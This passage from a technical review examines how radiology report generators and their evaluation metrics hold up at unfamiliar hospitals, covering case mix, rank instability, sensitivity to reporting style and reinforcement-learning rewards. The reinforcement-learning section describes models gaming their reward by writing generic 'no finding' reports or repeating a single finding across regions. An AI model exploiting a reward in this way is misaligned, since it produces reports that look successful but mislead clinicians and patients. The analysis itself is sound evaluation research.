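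$$91.95\,p + 41.98\,(1-p) = 41.98 + 49.97\,p$$

in percent. Every extra ten percentage points of normal studies raises the rate by about five points. A hospital with 60% normal studies would see 72% of reports free of significant error, and a hospital with 20% would see 52%. Someone comparing the two figures might conclude that MAIRA-2 had failed to generalise to the second hospital, although its accuracy on normal and on abnormal studies was the same at both.

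The next table applies the same calculation to several mixes of patients.

| Share of normal studies | Example | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | MIMIC-CXR test split, stricter count | 47.5% | 48.3% |
| 20% | Hypothetical hospital | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| 40% | ReXGradient test set, estimated | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| 54% | Usual IU X-ray test split | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| 60% | Hypothetical hospital | 72.0% | 70.7% |

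The 40% share of normal studies in ReXGradient is an estimate from the published averages. MAIRA-2's average worst rating is 1.36 on normal studies, 2.55 on abnormal ones and 2.11 overall, so about 37% of the studies must be normal. The same calculation with MoERad-IU's RadCliQ scores gives 41%.

Which model performs better also depends on the share of normal studies at a hospital. MedVersa does slightly better on abnormal studies and MAIRA-2 on normal ones, so MedVersa leads where fewer than 31% of studies are normal and MAIRA-2 leads elsewhere. The differences are too small to guide a purchase, but they show that the ranking of two models can change between hospitals even when each model's accuracy on normal and abnormal studies stays the same.

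The mix of patients also helps explain why MedVersa did worse in the challenge on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset it was trained on, than at the 67 unfamiliar sites in ReXGradient. Its average worst rating was 2.74 on the MIMIC-CXR test set and 2.11 on ReXGradient. Reweighting the ReXGradient results to 11% normal studies, as in MIMIC-CXR, raises that average to about 2.41, so the smaller share of normal studies in MIMIC-CXR would account for roughly half of the difference.

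Much of the rest may come from how much there is to report in each abnormal study. *RadMatch* (2026), which uses a language model to match individual findings, also scores an empty report, whose only errors are omissions. The empty report's error score was 0.65 per study on IU X-ray (Indiana), 2.86 on MIMIC-CXR (Boston) and 3.16 on 62 studies from CheXpert Plus, so there is over four times as much to miss in a MIMIC-CXR study as in an IU X-ray one. On IU X-ray, a fixed normal template scored 0.381 and the best model, MAIRA-2, scored 0.369, a difference that was not statistically significant.

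Splitting studies into normal and abnormal therefore only partly corrects for differences between patients, because a patient with one small, old effusion and a patient in intensive care with five serious findings both count as abnormal. A hospital whose patients with abnormal X-rays were sicker than those in ReXGradient would probably get fewer acceptable reports than the table shows.

### Changes of rank between hospitals

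Zhang and colleagues also ranked the 24 models separately at 30 of the 67 sites. MAIRA-2 came first at eight of them and rarely fell below sixth. MedVersa came first at several, including sites 1, 14 and 19, but it fell to between 17th and 20th at sites 10, 22 and 28. CXRMate was first at sites 4, 14 and 16 and 21st at site 26. (Both MedVersa and CXRMate are listed as first at site 14, so they either tied or one entry is wrong.)

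The team draws conflicting conclusions from these rankings. In the results section, they call Libra and MAIRA-2 the most robust models across sites, but in the discussion they cite Libra as a less consistent model and blame its uniform training data. They cite MedVersa as an example of the consistency that comes from diverse data, although its rank varied widely and the reports it trained on came from MIMIC-CXR alone. The site rankings therefore don't support the claim that diverse training data made these generators more consistent.

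A more basic problem is that a rank shows how a model compares with the others, not how accurate it is. Suppose a model's reports are equally accurate at two hospitals, with an average worst rating of 2.11 at both. It would come first if the other models averaged between 2.12 and 2.22 at one hospital, and last if they averaged between 2.00 and 2.10 at the other.

Only 0.12 separates first place from 19th over the whole test set, so even a small change in a model's average can move it many places down the ranking. A site contributes about 150 studies on average, and with that many, chance alone can move a model's average by about 0.15 in either direction. (This is a 95% range, based on the spread of ratings that MAIRA-2's rates imply. With 300 studies it would be about 0.11.) All the models are tested on the same studies at a site, which cancels out some of this noise, but many changes of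 several places could still be due to chance.

Some of the changes probably have a systematic cause, though not necessarily a change in accuracy. MedVersa and MAIRA-2 could swap places because of the share of normal studies, as calculated above. Reporting style may also matter, since many ReXGradient reports are structured and a model that writes in a similar format may match them more closely.

Stable ranks are equally hard to interpret. If one hospital's portable X-ray machine produced poor images, all 24 models might do much worse there and still finish in the same order. MAIRA-2's stable rank shows that it usually kept up with the other models, but its reports may still have been less accurate at some of the 30 sites than at others.

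MedVersa's falls to 17th, 19th and 20th could well reflect real weaknesses, but the ranks alone can't show whether serious errors affected 1% or 20% more of its reports at those sites. Working that out would require each site's error rates, with normal and abnormal studies reported separately.

### Newer tests on unfamiliar hospitals

Three studies from October and November 2026 make a more direct comparison, because each reports a model's score both on MIMIC-CXR, which it was trained on, and on data from elsewhere. Raghaw and colleagues tested CliQ-RRG on ReXGradient-160K, the public collection from 79 US sites. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RadCarve on 915 studies from PadChest-GR, the Spanish collection. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues,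 2026) tested RG-MVR on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China.

| Model | Unfamiliar data | Score | MIMIC-CXR | Unfamiliar data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliQ-RRG | 79 US sites | CheXbert F1, question-and-answer reports | 0.639 | 0.581 | −9% |
| CliQ-RRG | 79 US sites | RadGraph F1, question-and-answer reports | 0.325 | 0.289 | −11% |
| RadCarve | Spanish hospital | Micro F1, 14 labels | 0.534 | 0.508 | −5% |
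| RadCarve | Spanish hospital | Micro F1, five diseases | 0.566 | 0.398 | −30% |
| RG-MVR | Dalian hospital | CheXbert F1 | 0.483 | 0.071 | −85% |

CliQ-RRG's small decline is encouraging, but it was measured on reports in an unusual format. After the model drafts an ordinary report, a language model rewrites it as yes-or-no questions with answers, such as "Is there a pleural effusion? No." Every pair names a condition and gives an explicit verdict, which makes the text easier for CheXbert and RadGraph to process. Raghaw and colleagues warn that the scores may not be comparable with those of narrative reports. On ReXGradient, they scored the narrative drafts only with word-based metrics.

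Another version of CliQ-RRG, trained on IU X-ray, had a higher CheXbert F1 on ReXGradient (0.502), whose hospitals it had never seen, than on IU X-ray (0.445). A plausible explanation is that the findings in ReXGradient are more common or easier to label, since the model is unlikely to have interpreted unfamiliar X-rays more accurately. The same difference could also have reduced the drop in score for the version trained in Boston. The published results also pool all 79 sites, so a large drop at a few of them could go unnoticed.

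Raghaw and colleagues rely mainly on expert review to show that the question-and-answer pairs are clinically valid. A senior radiologist compared 500 pairs with the reference reports and found 467 fully acceptable, 31 clinically acceptable and two "hallucinated", a category that covers both contradicted and unsupported findings. This gives a reliability rate of 99.6%. But the radiologist judged each pair separately, so the rate does not account for diseases that no pair mentioned. A report made entirely of correct answers could still leave out the most important finding.

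### Different answers from one Spanish hospital

RadCarve first predicts which groups of anatomical regions to describe, then writes the text for each group separately. On the Spanish dataset PadChest-GR, its F1 barely changed when calculated over all 14 CheXbert labels but fell by 30% on the five diseases in F1-5. Whether RadCarve appears to generalise well to Spain therefore depends on which score is used.

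The results for R2Gen-Mamba, another model in the comparison, suggest why. It was the weakest of the group on MIMIC-CXR, but its 14-label F1 rose from 0.363 there to 0.455 in Spain, the second-best result, while its five-disease F1 fell from 0.329 to 0.210. Better disease recognition would be unlikely to explain both changes. The 14 labels include "No Finding", and the Spanish reports may describe many abnormalities that are not on CheXbert's list. CheXbert could label those reports "No Finding", which would raise the score of a model that tends to write normal reports.

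The five-disease score has the opposite weakness, because it falls when the diseases become rarer. It fell by 30% to 51% for all five models Yang and colleagues tested on PadChest-GR, so part of the decline probably comes from the patients or the translated reference reports.

The comparison with MIMIC-CXR is also unfair for two of the five models, ChEX and PriorRG. Yang and colleagues tested them on 32,711 Boston images, of which only 556 belong to the official MIMIC-CXR test split. Both models were trained on the official training split, which probably included many of the other images. Their scores in Boston may therefore be too high, which would exaggerate their decline in Spain. RadCarve, RGRG and R2Gen-Mamba were trained on a split that avoids this problem, and their five-disease scores fell by 30%, 43% and 36%, respectively.

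The team excluded MAIRA-2 from the Spanish test because it had been trained on PadChest reports. RadCarve was not trained on those reports, but it uses Rad-DINO, an image encoder that other researchers had pretrained on chest X-rays. Those X-rays probably included PadChest images, in which case the hospital was not strictly new to RadCarve either.

### Twenty-two examinations in Dalian

RG-MVR's result is by far the worst of the three. The model retrieves reports on similar-looking X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and a classifier predicts which findings the new report should mention and whether each is present. The decoder then writes the report from the image, the retrieved text and these predictions. In Dalian its CheXbert F1 was 0.071 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.155), while a simpler baseline model scored 0.099 (0 to 0.227).

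CheXbert checked the reference reports from 22 examinations for 14 labels each, making 308 yes-or-no decisions. Fan and colleagues report that 87.5% of the labels in RG-MVR's reports were wrong, and that its reports included 7.37% of the labels absent from the references. The following whole numbers fit these rates and the corresponding rates for the baseline.

| Model | Labels asserted | Correct | Wrong | Missed, out of 23 |
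|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-MVR | 24 | 3 | 21 | 20 |
| Baseline | 53 | 4 | 49 | 19 |
| RG-MVR given the correct labels | 19 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

RG-MVR found only 3 of the 23 positive labels (13%) in Dalian, compared with 52% on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston. Recall doesn't fall merely because a disease is rarer, so this drop is better evidence of lost accuracy than a drop in F1 alone. The false-positive rate hardly changed, from 8.1% in Boston to 7.4% in Dalian, so the main problem was that the model missed more of the findings that were present.

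For the last row of the table, Fan and colleagues replaced the classifier's predictions with the correct labels, taken from the reference reports. F1 rose to 0.462, which suggests that the classifier's failure to recognise disease caused much of the problem. No hospital could use the model this way, because the correct labels come from the report the model is supposed to write. Even with these labels, RadGraph F1 stayed at about 0.08, so the reports still differed greatly from the references in detail or wording.

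Two physicians also reviewed the reports and found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of RG-MVR's 22 reports and in all 22 of the baseline's. Fewer of RG-MVR's reports contained unsupported comparisons with earlier examinations (9, against 20 for the baseline) or unsupported statements about devices or procedures (7 against 15). In a separate, earlier review, clinicians found a missed major finding in 15 of the 22 cases. Neither review was a formal blinded study, and the team had to match the texts afterwards to work out which model had written each report.

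The Dalian patients were also far from typical. All but one had an abnormality of the pleura or chest cavity, seven had a nodule or other dense lesion, and four had had surgery. RG-MVR may also handle these findings badly in Boston, which could help explain its lower accuracy in Dalian. A shortage of normal studies can't explain the difference, because few patients in the Boston test split are normal either. CheXbert works on English text, so the reference reports had presumably been translated, which could have further reduced the number of matches.

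A sample this small can still reveal a serious failure. If 20 of 22 reports contain a wrong or unsupported statement, the true rate for similar patients is probably between 71% and 99%, and even the low end is too high for unsupervised use. The sample cannot show whether RG-MVR is better or worse than the baseline overall, how it would do on the hospital's ordinary patients, or whether other Chinese hospitals would see the same decline. It also could not have shown that the model was safe, because even if the physicians had found no errors in the 22 reports, the true error rate could have been as high as about 13%.

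## Can the scores be trusted where reports are written differently?

A generator can score low at a new hospital partly because the reference reports there are worded differently from the Boston reports that most generators learned to imitate. For most of the usual scores, this effect is large enough to look like a serious loss of accuracy. Scores that use a capable language model to count errors are much less sensitive to style, but it still affects them.

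### ReXamine-Global

Banerjee and colleagues designed ReXamine-Global to measure the effect of style while keeping the clinical content the same. They drew 40 chest X-ray reports at random from each of six hospitals in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon, with a focus on emergency departments and intensive care. The Taiwanese reports are full of abbreviations ("Rt" for right), the American ones are long and often have subsections, and the German ones were machine-translated, which left odd phrases such as "Gastric tube subphrenically blanked out".

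GPT-4 then produced two more versions of each of the 240 reports. It first rewrote the report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, keeping the content, and then altered a few lines of that version to introduce errors, such as denying a finding or changing its location. The version with errors, called the candidate, stands in for the output of a good but imperfect generator trained in Boston.

Seven scores compared each candidate with both the original report and the restyled one. The two references describe the same findings, so the candidate has the same errors against either. An ideal score would therefore be the same for both, and any change must come from the wording.

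| Score | Mean, original reference | Mean, restyled reference | Mean t-statistic | Agreement with experts, original | Agreement with experts, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | −27.23 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.86 | −29.72 | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.65 | 0.79 | −6.29 | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.42 | 0.68 | −13.66 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
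| RadCliQ-v0 | 2.39 | 0.86 | −20.50 | −0.22 to 0.21 | −0.12 to 0.35 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.52 | −0.61 | −22.23 | −0.25 to 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| FineRadScore with GPT-4 | 4.29 | 4.05 | −1.07 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

Lower scores are better for RadCliQ and FineRadScore, and higher scores are better for the other metrics. The ranges run from the hospital with the lowest agreement to the one with the highest.

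Six of the seven scores rated the same errors as significantly milder when the styles matched, at all six hospitals. The t-statistic shows how consistent the change was:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average change in the score, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $n$ is 40, the number of reports per hospital. The signs are set so that a negative $t$ means a better score against the restyled reference. BERTScore's mean $t$ of −29.72 implies that the average change was almost five times its standard deviation, so nearly every report must have scored better. CheXbert similarity, which ReXrank calls SembScore, changed less consistently, and FineRadScore did not change significantly at any hospital.

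Rewording the reference improved RadCliQ-v1 by 1.13 on average, which is more than the 1.03 gap between the best and worst of the 24 generators on MIMIC-CXR in the ReXrank Challenge. The average fell to −0.61. RadCliQ is usually presented as its reciprocal, which doesn't work for negative scores. The reciprocal of −0.61 is −1.6, so a leaderboard ranked by 1/RadCliQ would put these reports last, although they have the best scores.

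### Agreement with experts at each hospital

Two physicians counted the errors in the candidate reports. Banerjee and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation to check whether each score ranked a hospital's reports in the same order as the physicians' counts. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With the original references, FineRadScore's correlation ranged from 0.34 in Germany to 0.60 in Saudi Arabia. Every other score had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals.

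BLEU-2 had a negative correlation at all six, so reports with better scores tended to have more errors. Length is a likely reason, because a long report has more words to match and more lines in which GPT-4 could insert an error. One candidate scored 0.42 despite six errors, including several findings placed on the wrong side and an invented pneumothorax. Another had one error but scored 0.09, because the original was a single sentence about bronchitis and the candidate also ruled out other abnormalities.

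Restyling the reference reports improved agreement in most cases. Banerjee and colleagues write that FineRadScore's correlation rose at every hospital, but their table shows that it fell from 0.60 to 0.52 in Saudi Arabia. Each of the other six scores still had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals.

The results are better evidence that the six weaker scores track errors poorly in general than that they work at some hospitals and fail at others. With 40 reports, a score unrelated to the number of errors would usually have a correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3, and most of the results for these six scores lie in that range. CheXbert similarity's correlations of 0.45 in Taiwan and −0.06 in Lebanon may therefore differ largely by chance.

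### Weaknesses of the experiment

The comparison with the restyled reference is easier than any real test. GPT-4 had instructions to change only a few lines and keep the rest exactly the same, so the candidate shares whole sentences with that reference, which explains the average BLEU-2 of 0.71. By comparison, the highest BLEU-2 on MIMIC-CXR in the ReXrank Challenge was 0.246, for Libra. A generator tested at its home hospital matches the local style without copying the sentences, so the real effect of style is probably much smaller than it appears in the table.

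FineRadScore's advantage may also be overstated. GPT-4 wrote the candidates and did the scoring, and it could be better at recognising its own kind of error. It also inserted the errors line by line, which suits this version of FineRadScore because it counts the lines that need correction. Style may still have an effect, even though no single hospital showed a significant change. FineRadScore was slightly better against the restyled reference at all six hospitals, and combining the six results gives a $t$ of about −2.6, which would rarely happen by chance. Either some sensitivity to style remains or GPT-4 sometimes changed the content when it restyled a report. A clinical expert checked only 10 of the restyled reports.

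Artificial errors may not resemble those of real generators. The published instructions give examples of reversed and altered findings but not of omitted ones, which are common in practice. Inserted errors can also be milder than intended. *RadMatch* used a language model to insert errors into a set of CT reports. All were meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant.

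The expert counts are also a limited standard. The two raters were an internist and a radiology resident, a doctor still training in the specialty. Each worked alone, counting the errors in 120 reports, and the counts ignore severity. In one case, the original report ruled out consolidation, but the candidate report described consolidation and infiltrates, which suggest pneumonia. The expert counted this as one error, so Banerjee and colleagues treat the low RadGraph F1 of 0.35 as a failure of the score. A doctor who had to act on the report might think the low score was about right.

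### One generated report, twelve references

A newer experiment avoids most of these problems by using the output of real generators and rewriting only the references. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite reports from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, IU X-ray and ReXGradient-160K in up to 12 ways, such as condensing the normal findings, adding headings or using synonyms. Thirteen radiologists checked a sample of 480 pairs and found a difference that could change a clinical decision in only six.

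The team then scored nine generators against each version. For each type of rewriting, they measured how much each generator's average score changed on each dataset, then calculated the spread of the middle half of these changes. The table gives that spread as a multiple of the score's normal variation between models and datasets.

| Score | Average over the 12 types of rewriting | Most disruptive type |
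|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| RaTEScore | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |

CRIMSON and GREEN, the two scores that use a language model to find errors, are again the most stable. CRIMSON does best partly because it ignores normal findings. The spread measures how unevenly a rewriting affects the models' scores, which is what changes their ranking. A rewriting that lowered every model's score equally would have a spread of zero, so these figures can understate the effect of style when comparing the same model at two hospitals.

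An example from IU X-ray shows that GREEN can still make large errors when the reference report is worded differently. The generator CheXagent missed an old granuloma (a small scar-like nodule) but correctly described the normal findings. GREEN gave its report 0.833, the score that five matches and one significant error would produce. When the reference summarised the normal findings in fewer words, with the same clinical meaning, GREEN no longer counted them as matches, and the score for the same generated report fell to 0.

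Rewriting can also change which model appears to be better. On MIMIC-CXR, Libra had a significantly better RadCliQ than CheXOne, another generator, with the original references. Across the 12 rewritings, Libra was significantly better in two, CheXOne in six, and the two tied in four. On ReXGradient-160K, merging separate mentions of the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) into "cardiomediastinal" helped MedVersa, which uses that word in 59.6% of its reports, and hurt MedGemma-4B, which uses it in 0.7%.

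### When several scores agree

Agreement between several scores makes a result more trustworthy only if the scores don't share the same weakness. In the ReXrank Challenge, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between BERTScore and 1/RadCliQ on IU X-ray, and of 0.84 between RadGraph F1 and 1/RadCliQ. RadCliQ is calculated partly from BERTScore and RadGraph F1, so these high correlations are expected and aren't independent confirmation. GREEN and FineRadScore had a correlation of 0.59 with each other, and mostly below 0.60 with the older scores.

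The pattern was similar on all four datasets, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. This suggests that the scores are related in a stable way, but not that they are accurate. If a new reporting style lowered BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ together, the correlations between them could stay just as high.

A high score for a report's impression can also be a weak sign that its findings are accurate. In August 2026, *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* tested this with RadVLM, a generator for chest X-rays, which wrote findings for 3,000 Indiana studies and then wrote each impression from its own findings. The impressions had an average BERTScore of 0.498, and the findings had an average RadGraph F1 of 0.251. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.178, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. A rise of 0.10 in BERTScore corresponded to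 a rise of about 0.03 in RadGraph F1.

The impressions were also easier to read than the radiologists', at a US school grade level of 11.7 compared with 15.3. But one radiologist who reviewed 100 of the cases found that the impressions missed subtle abnormalities in about 23, gave the wrong side in about six, and reversed a negation or expressed the wrong level of certainty in about five. This review shows that fluent text can be inaccurate. The weak correlation is less convincing evidence of that, because RadGraph F1 is very sensitive to wording. Some findings with low scores may have been correct but phrased differently from the Indiana reports.

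### Faulty values in published tables

A surprising score can also be a mistake in the software or the table. Several checks suggest that the faulty GREEN score for MAIRA-2 on IU X-ray is ReXrank's 0.194, not the 0.584 that Mondal and colleagues got:

- MAIRA-2 ranks third of 24 on FineRadScore and fifth on 1/RadCliQ on this dataset, but 23rd on GREEN.
- Nearly every model has a higher GREEN score on IU X-ray than on MIMIC-CXR. The only exceptions are MAIRA-2 and LLM-CXR, which is last on almost everything.
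- The difference in test sets can't explain the gap, because ReXrank's has a higher share of normal studies, which should raise GREEN rather than lower it.

Zhang and colleagues already reported the value as 0.19 ± 0.02 in the original leaderboard paper. The narrow margin accounts only for the chance selection of studies, so it doesn't rule out a fault that affects all of them. A single wrong value can also distort later analyses. Across the 24 models' averages on IU X-ray, the correlation between GREEN and 1/FineRadScore is about 0.69, but it rises to about 0.88 if MAIRA-2 is left out.

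CXRMate and CXRMate-RRG24 have seven identical values on MIMIC-CXR. On ReXGradient they differ on all eight scores, with GREEN scores of 0.550 and 0.408, so someone probably copied part of a row. The table doesn't show which model the seven values belong to, so neither model's MIMIC-CXR results should be used until someone recalculates them.

Model names on the leaderboard can also be wrong. The "GPT4V" results came from a model that Zhang and colleagues identify as "gpt4o05132024", apparently GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

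### Separating style from accuracy

When a score drops at a new hospital, comparing different types of score is a quick first check. If the wording scores fall but the label scores and error counts hold up, style or format is the likelier cause. The ReXrank results for CheXpert Plus contain a striking example. A generator trained on that dataset had these scores when it wrote only findings and when it wrote findings and an impression:

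| Score | Findings only | Findings and impression |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 1/RadCliQ | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| SembScore | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GREEN | 0.24 | 0.36 |

When the generator added impressions to its reports on CheXpert Plus, its BERTScore fell almost to zero, while its label score stayed the same and its GREEN score improved. Adding impressions hardly changed its BERTScore on the other three datasets. The most likely explanation is that the sections didn't match. Only 62 of the 200 CheXpert Plus test studies have findings, so many of the two-section reports were probably compared with a reference that had only an impression. Someone who looked only at 1/RadCliQ could have mistaken the mismatch for a clinical failure.

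This check can't settle the question on its own, because label scores also change with the mix of diseases. A more direct method is to rewrite the new hospital's references in the style of the home hospital and score the same generated reports again. If $H$ is the score at home, $N$ the score at the new hospital and $N^*$ the score there with restyled references, the drop has two parts:

$$H - N = (N^* - N) + (H - N^*)$$

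Suppose RadGraph F1 is 0.27 at the training hospital, 0.19 at the new hospital, and 0.25 at the new hospital after reports are rewritten to remove differences in style. Style then explains 0.06 of the 0.08 drop. The remaining 0.02 could come from a loss of accuracy, sicker patients or mistakes in the rewriting, so normal and abnormal studies still need separate results.

Another option is to rewrite both the generated report and the reference in one neutral style. A language model should rewrite them separately, since it might otherwise copy details from one to the other. The main risk is that rewriting may change the content. Mondal and colleagues had two language models rearrange 100 of their generator's reports into a fixed anatomical order. BLEU-4 fell from 0.159 to 0.071 with Llama-3-8B and to 0.053 with GPT-4 Turbo, while the micro CheXbert F1 stayed within 0.005 of its original 0.563.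 The rewriting evidently kept most of the content, but in some examples it changed stable pulmonary oedema to no oedema, or an uncertain finding to a definite one. A radiologist judged 92 of GPT-4 Turbo's rearranged reports free of errors, compared with 66 of Llama-3-8B's. A better series of prompts raised Llama-3-8B's count to 85.

Such mistakes matter because the differences under study are often as small. If rewriting introduces mistakes into 5% of reports, the scores can't show whether a generator makes 3% more errors at one hospital than at another. Rewriting can also hide a generator's mistakes, for instance by removing an unsupported claim that a finding is "stable". Radiologists therefore need to compare a sample of reports, including generated ones, before and after rewriting.

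Structured reports, which have a fixed heading or field for each part of the chest, remove much of the variation in wording, but only if both reports use the same structure. If only one does, the scores can worsen considerably. Jeong and colleagues found that giving the references a structured format could shift RadCliQ by more than its normal variation between models and datasets. In tests on spine MRI reports, *Beyond Fluency* (2026) found that superficial structural changes lowered BERTScore by 11.5% and BLEU by 12.6%, while reversed negations lowered scores by only 6.6% and swapped locations by 5.3%.

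The conversion also needs a rule for empty fields, because filling them with "normal" turns a finding that the generator never mentioned into one that it ruled out. *RadMatch* deals with this by comparing individual findings and not penalising a report for leaving out routine normal statements, which it treats as a matter of house style. It still penalises leaving out a normal finding that answers the doctor's question, such as "no pulmonary embolism" when the scan was done to look for one. At hospitals with brief reports, this method can penalise correct findings, because the program treats any abnormality missing from the reference as absent. If a generator correctly describes an old scar that the radiologist didn't bother to mention, the program counts it as an error.

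How far a test should remove the effects of writing style depends on its purpose. For general comparisons of models, Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring the models against several equivalent reference reports and publishing how much the scores and rankings vary. For a hospital choosing a generator for its own use, they recommend reference reports that follow local conventions, since its doctors may need reports in that form.

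## Which training methods carry over to unseen hospitals?

A generator trained only to imitate reports learns its training hospital's phrasing as well as the medical content. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the content of whole reports, seems to make the model less dependent on local phrasing and has often raised scores at unseen hospitals. However, much of this evidence is hard to interpret because the same scores were used both as the reward and to measure the improvement.

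### Imitation and reward

The imitation loss weights every token equally, although most tokens in a radiology report belong to stock phrases such as "the heart size is". A model can therefore lower its loss substantially by learning how one hospital's radiologists write. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) masked 10% of the tokens in 10,000 generated reports to measure how unevenly the clinical content is spread. CheXbert's labels changed at a rate of 32.7% when they masked the tokens with the most influence on it, compared with 16.4% when they masked random tokens.

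Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned by imitation. The model writes several reports for the same X-ray, and a program scores each one against the reference. In the common method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), each report then gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the report's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes the text of reports with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. A reworded report loses nothing, provided its reward is just as high.

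The choice of reward therefore affects which reports training favours. Suppose the group consists of candidates A and B from the worked example, where A is correct but reworded and B denies the effusion. With CheXbert F1 as the reward, A gets 1 and B gets 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1, and training favours the correct report. With RadGraph F1, A gets 0.18 and B gets 0.61, so their advantages are −1 and +1, and training makes the denial more likely.

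A model can also raise its reward without describing the patient any better. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to a small general model that had not first learned by imitation. The model often wrote generic "no finding" reports, and its average over seven clinical scores on MIMIC-CXR was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the same model after imitation learning. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) rewarded a generator for locating each region of the chest and for describing it. When rewarded only for location, the model found the regions correctly but repeated the same finding for all of them. Rewarding only the description gave a slightly lower RadGraph F1 than using neither reward (20.3 compared with 21.2 out of 100).

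### Comparisons on unseen data

EditGRPO provides the cleanest comparison of training methods because the base model and the training hospital stay the same. Zhang, Malon and colleagues trained every version on MIMIC-CXR alone and also tested it on the Indiana and Spanish collections. To keep the model from collapsing into normal reports, half of each group is made up of copies that a program has edited by replacing, deleting or adding sentences to match the reference. The table gives the average of the paper's clinical scores.

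| Training | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.440 | 0.403 | 0.174 |
| Imitation, then a variant of GRPO | 0.453 | 0.416 | 0.193 |
| Imitation, then EditGRPO | 0.472 | 0.435 | 0.260 |

EditGRPO's average score was higher than imitation's by 7% in Boston, 8% in Indiana and 49% in Spain, so the gain did carry over. But of the seven scores in that average, only GREEN is reasonably independent of the training reward. The reward was the sum of three of the others (RadGraph F1, micro CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore), and the remaining three are also versions of CheXbert F1.

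The next table compares DEER, Lu and colleagues' own generator, with three other models trained only on MIMIC-CXR. DEER's main reward in training is the CheXbert F1 of each report, with a little BLEU-2 added late to improve the wording. The table's F1 scores are averaged over reports, so they aren't comparable with the micro and macro scores.

| Model | Training | F1, MIMIC-CXR | F1, IU X-ray | Share kept | BLEU-4, MIMIC-CXR → IU X-ray |
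|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMRG | Imitation | 0.476 | 0.211 | 44% | 0.112 → 0.098 |
| CoD | Imitation | 0.479 | 0.219 | 46% | 0.129 → 0.091 |
| OISA | With reinforcement learning | 0.504 | 0.225 | 45% | 0.121 → 0.122 |
| DEER | With reinforcement learning | 0.516 | 0.230 | 45% | 0.097 → 0.119 |

All four models kept about 45% of their F1 in Indiana. The two trained with reinforcement learning had slightly higher label accuracy in both places, but their drop was proportionally no smaller. Much of the drop probably comes from the milder disease in Indiana. Wording scores differed more clearly, with BLEU-4 falling for the two imitation models and holding steady or rising for the two reinforcement learning models. This would make sense if reinforcement learning mainly made the models' wording less like that of Boston radiologists. However, the four models differ in many other ways, and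 Lu and colleagues did not report results for an imitation-only version of DEER on IU X-ray.

*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in the opposite direction, from a model that lists diseases instead of writing reports. The team trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, to imitate written explanations of 2,000 Boston X-rays, then applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 more, rewarding agreement with the CheXpert labels. Reinforcement learning raised macro F1 on Stanford images by 23%, from 0.282 to 0.346, but lowered it on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) by 19%, from 0.299 to 0.243. The team concludes that the model had adapted to the labelling scheme rather than to the diseases, because the Boston and Stanford datasets share a scheme that the NIH dataset does not use.

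The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the Stanford test covers 14 labels and the NIH test only nine. On those nine, the Stanford score rose only from 0.264 to 0.274. Most of the 23% gain came from labels that the NIH test leaves out, especially lung opacity, which rose from 0.161 to 0.743. The score still fell on the NIH images, although some of the labels must be rare among only 488 images. That drop is a good reason not to assume that a gain in reward will carry over to another hospital.

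### How UniRG-CXR learned

UniRG-CXR, which Microsoft Research published in January 2026, is an attempt to train one generator for many hospitals. Liu and colleagues trained the general model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on over 560,000 studies from more than 80 institutions, drawn from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, ReXGradient-160K and IU X-ray. The model receives a frontal X-ray, the indication and the comparison line, plus the patient's previous X-ray and report if they exist.

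The model first made three passes through the data by imitation. Reinforcement learning followed in two stages, with 16 reports per X-ray. The first stage uses RadCliQ's own weights as the reward:

$$R_1 = 0.370\,B + 0.253\,S + 0.377\,G$$

where $B$ is BERTScore, $S$ is SembScore and $G$ is RadGraph F1. After one pass, the second stage adds a term for errors:

$$R_2 = R_1 + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{E + 1}$$

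Here $E$ is the number of errors CheXprompt counts in the report. A further penalty, with a weight of 0.03, keeps the model close to the version from the first stage.
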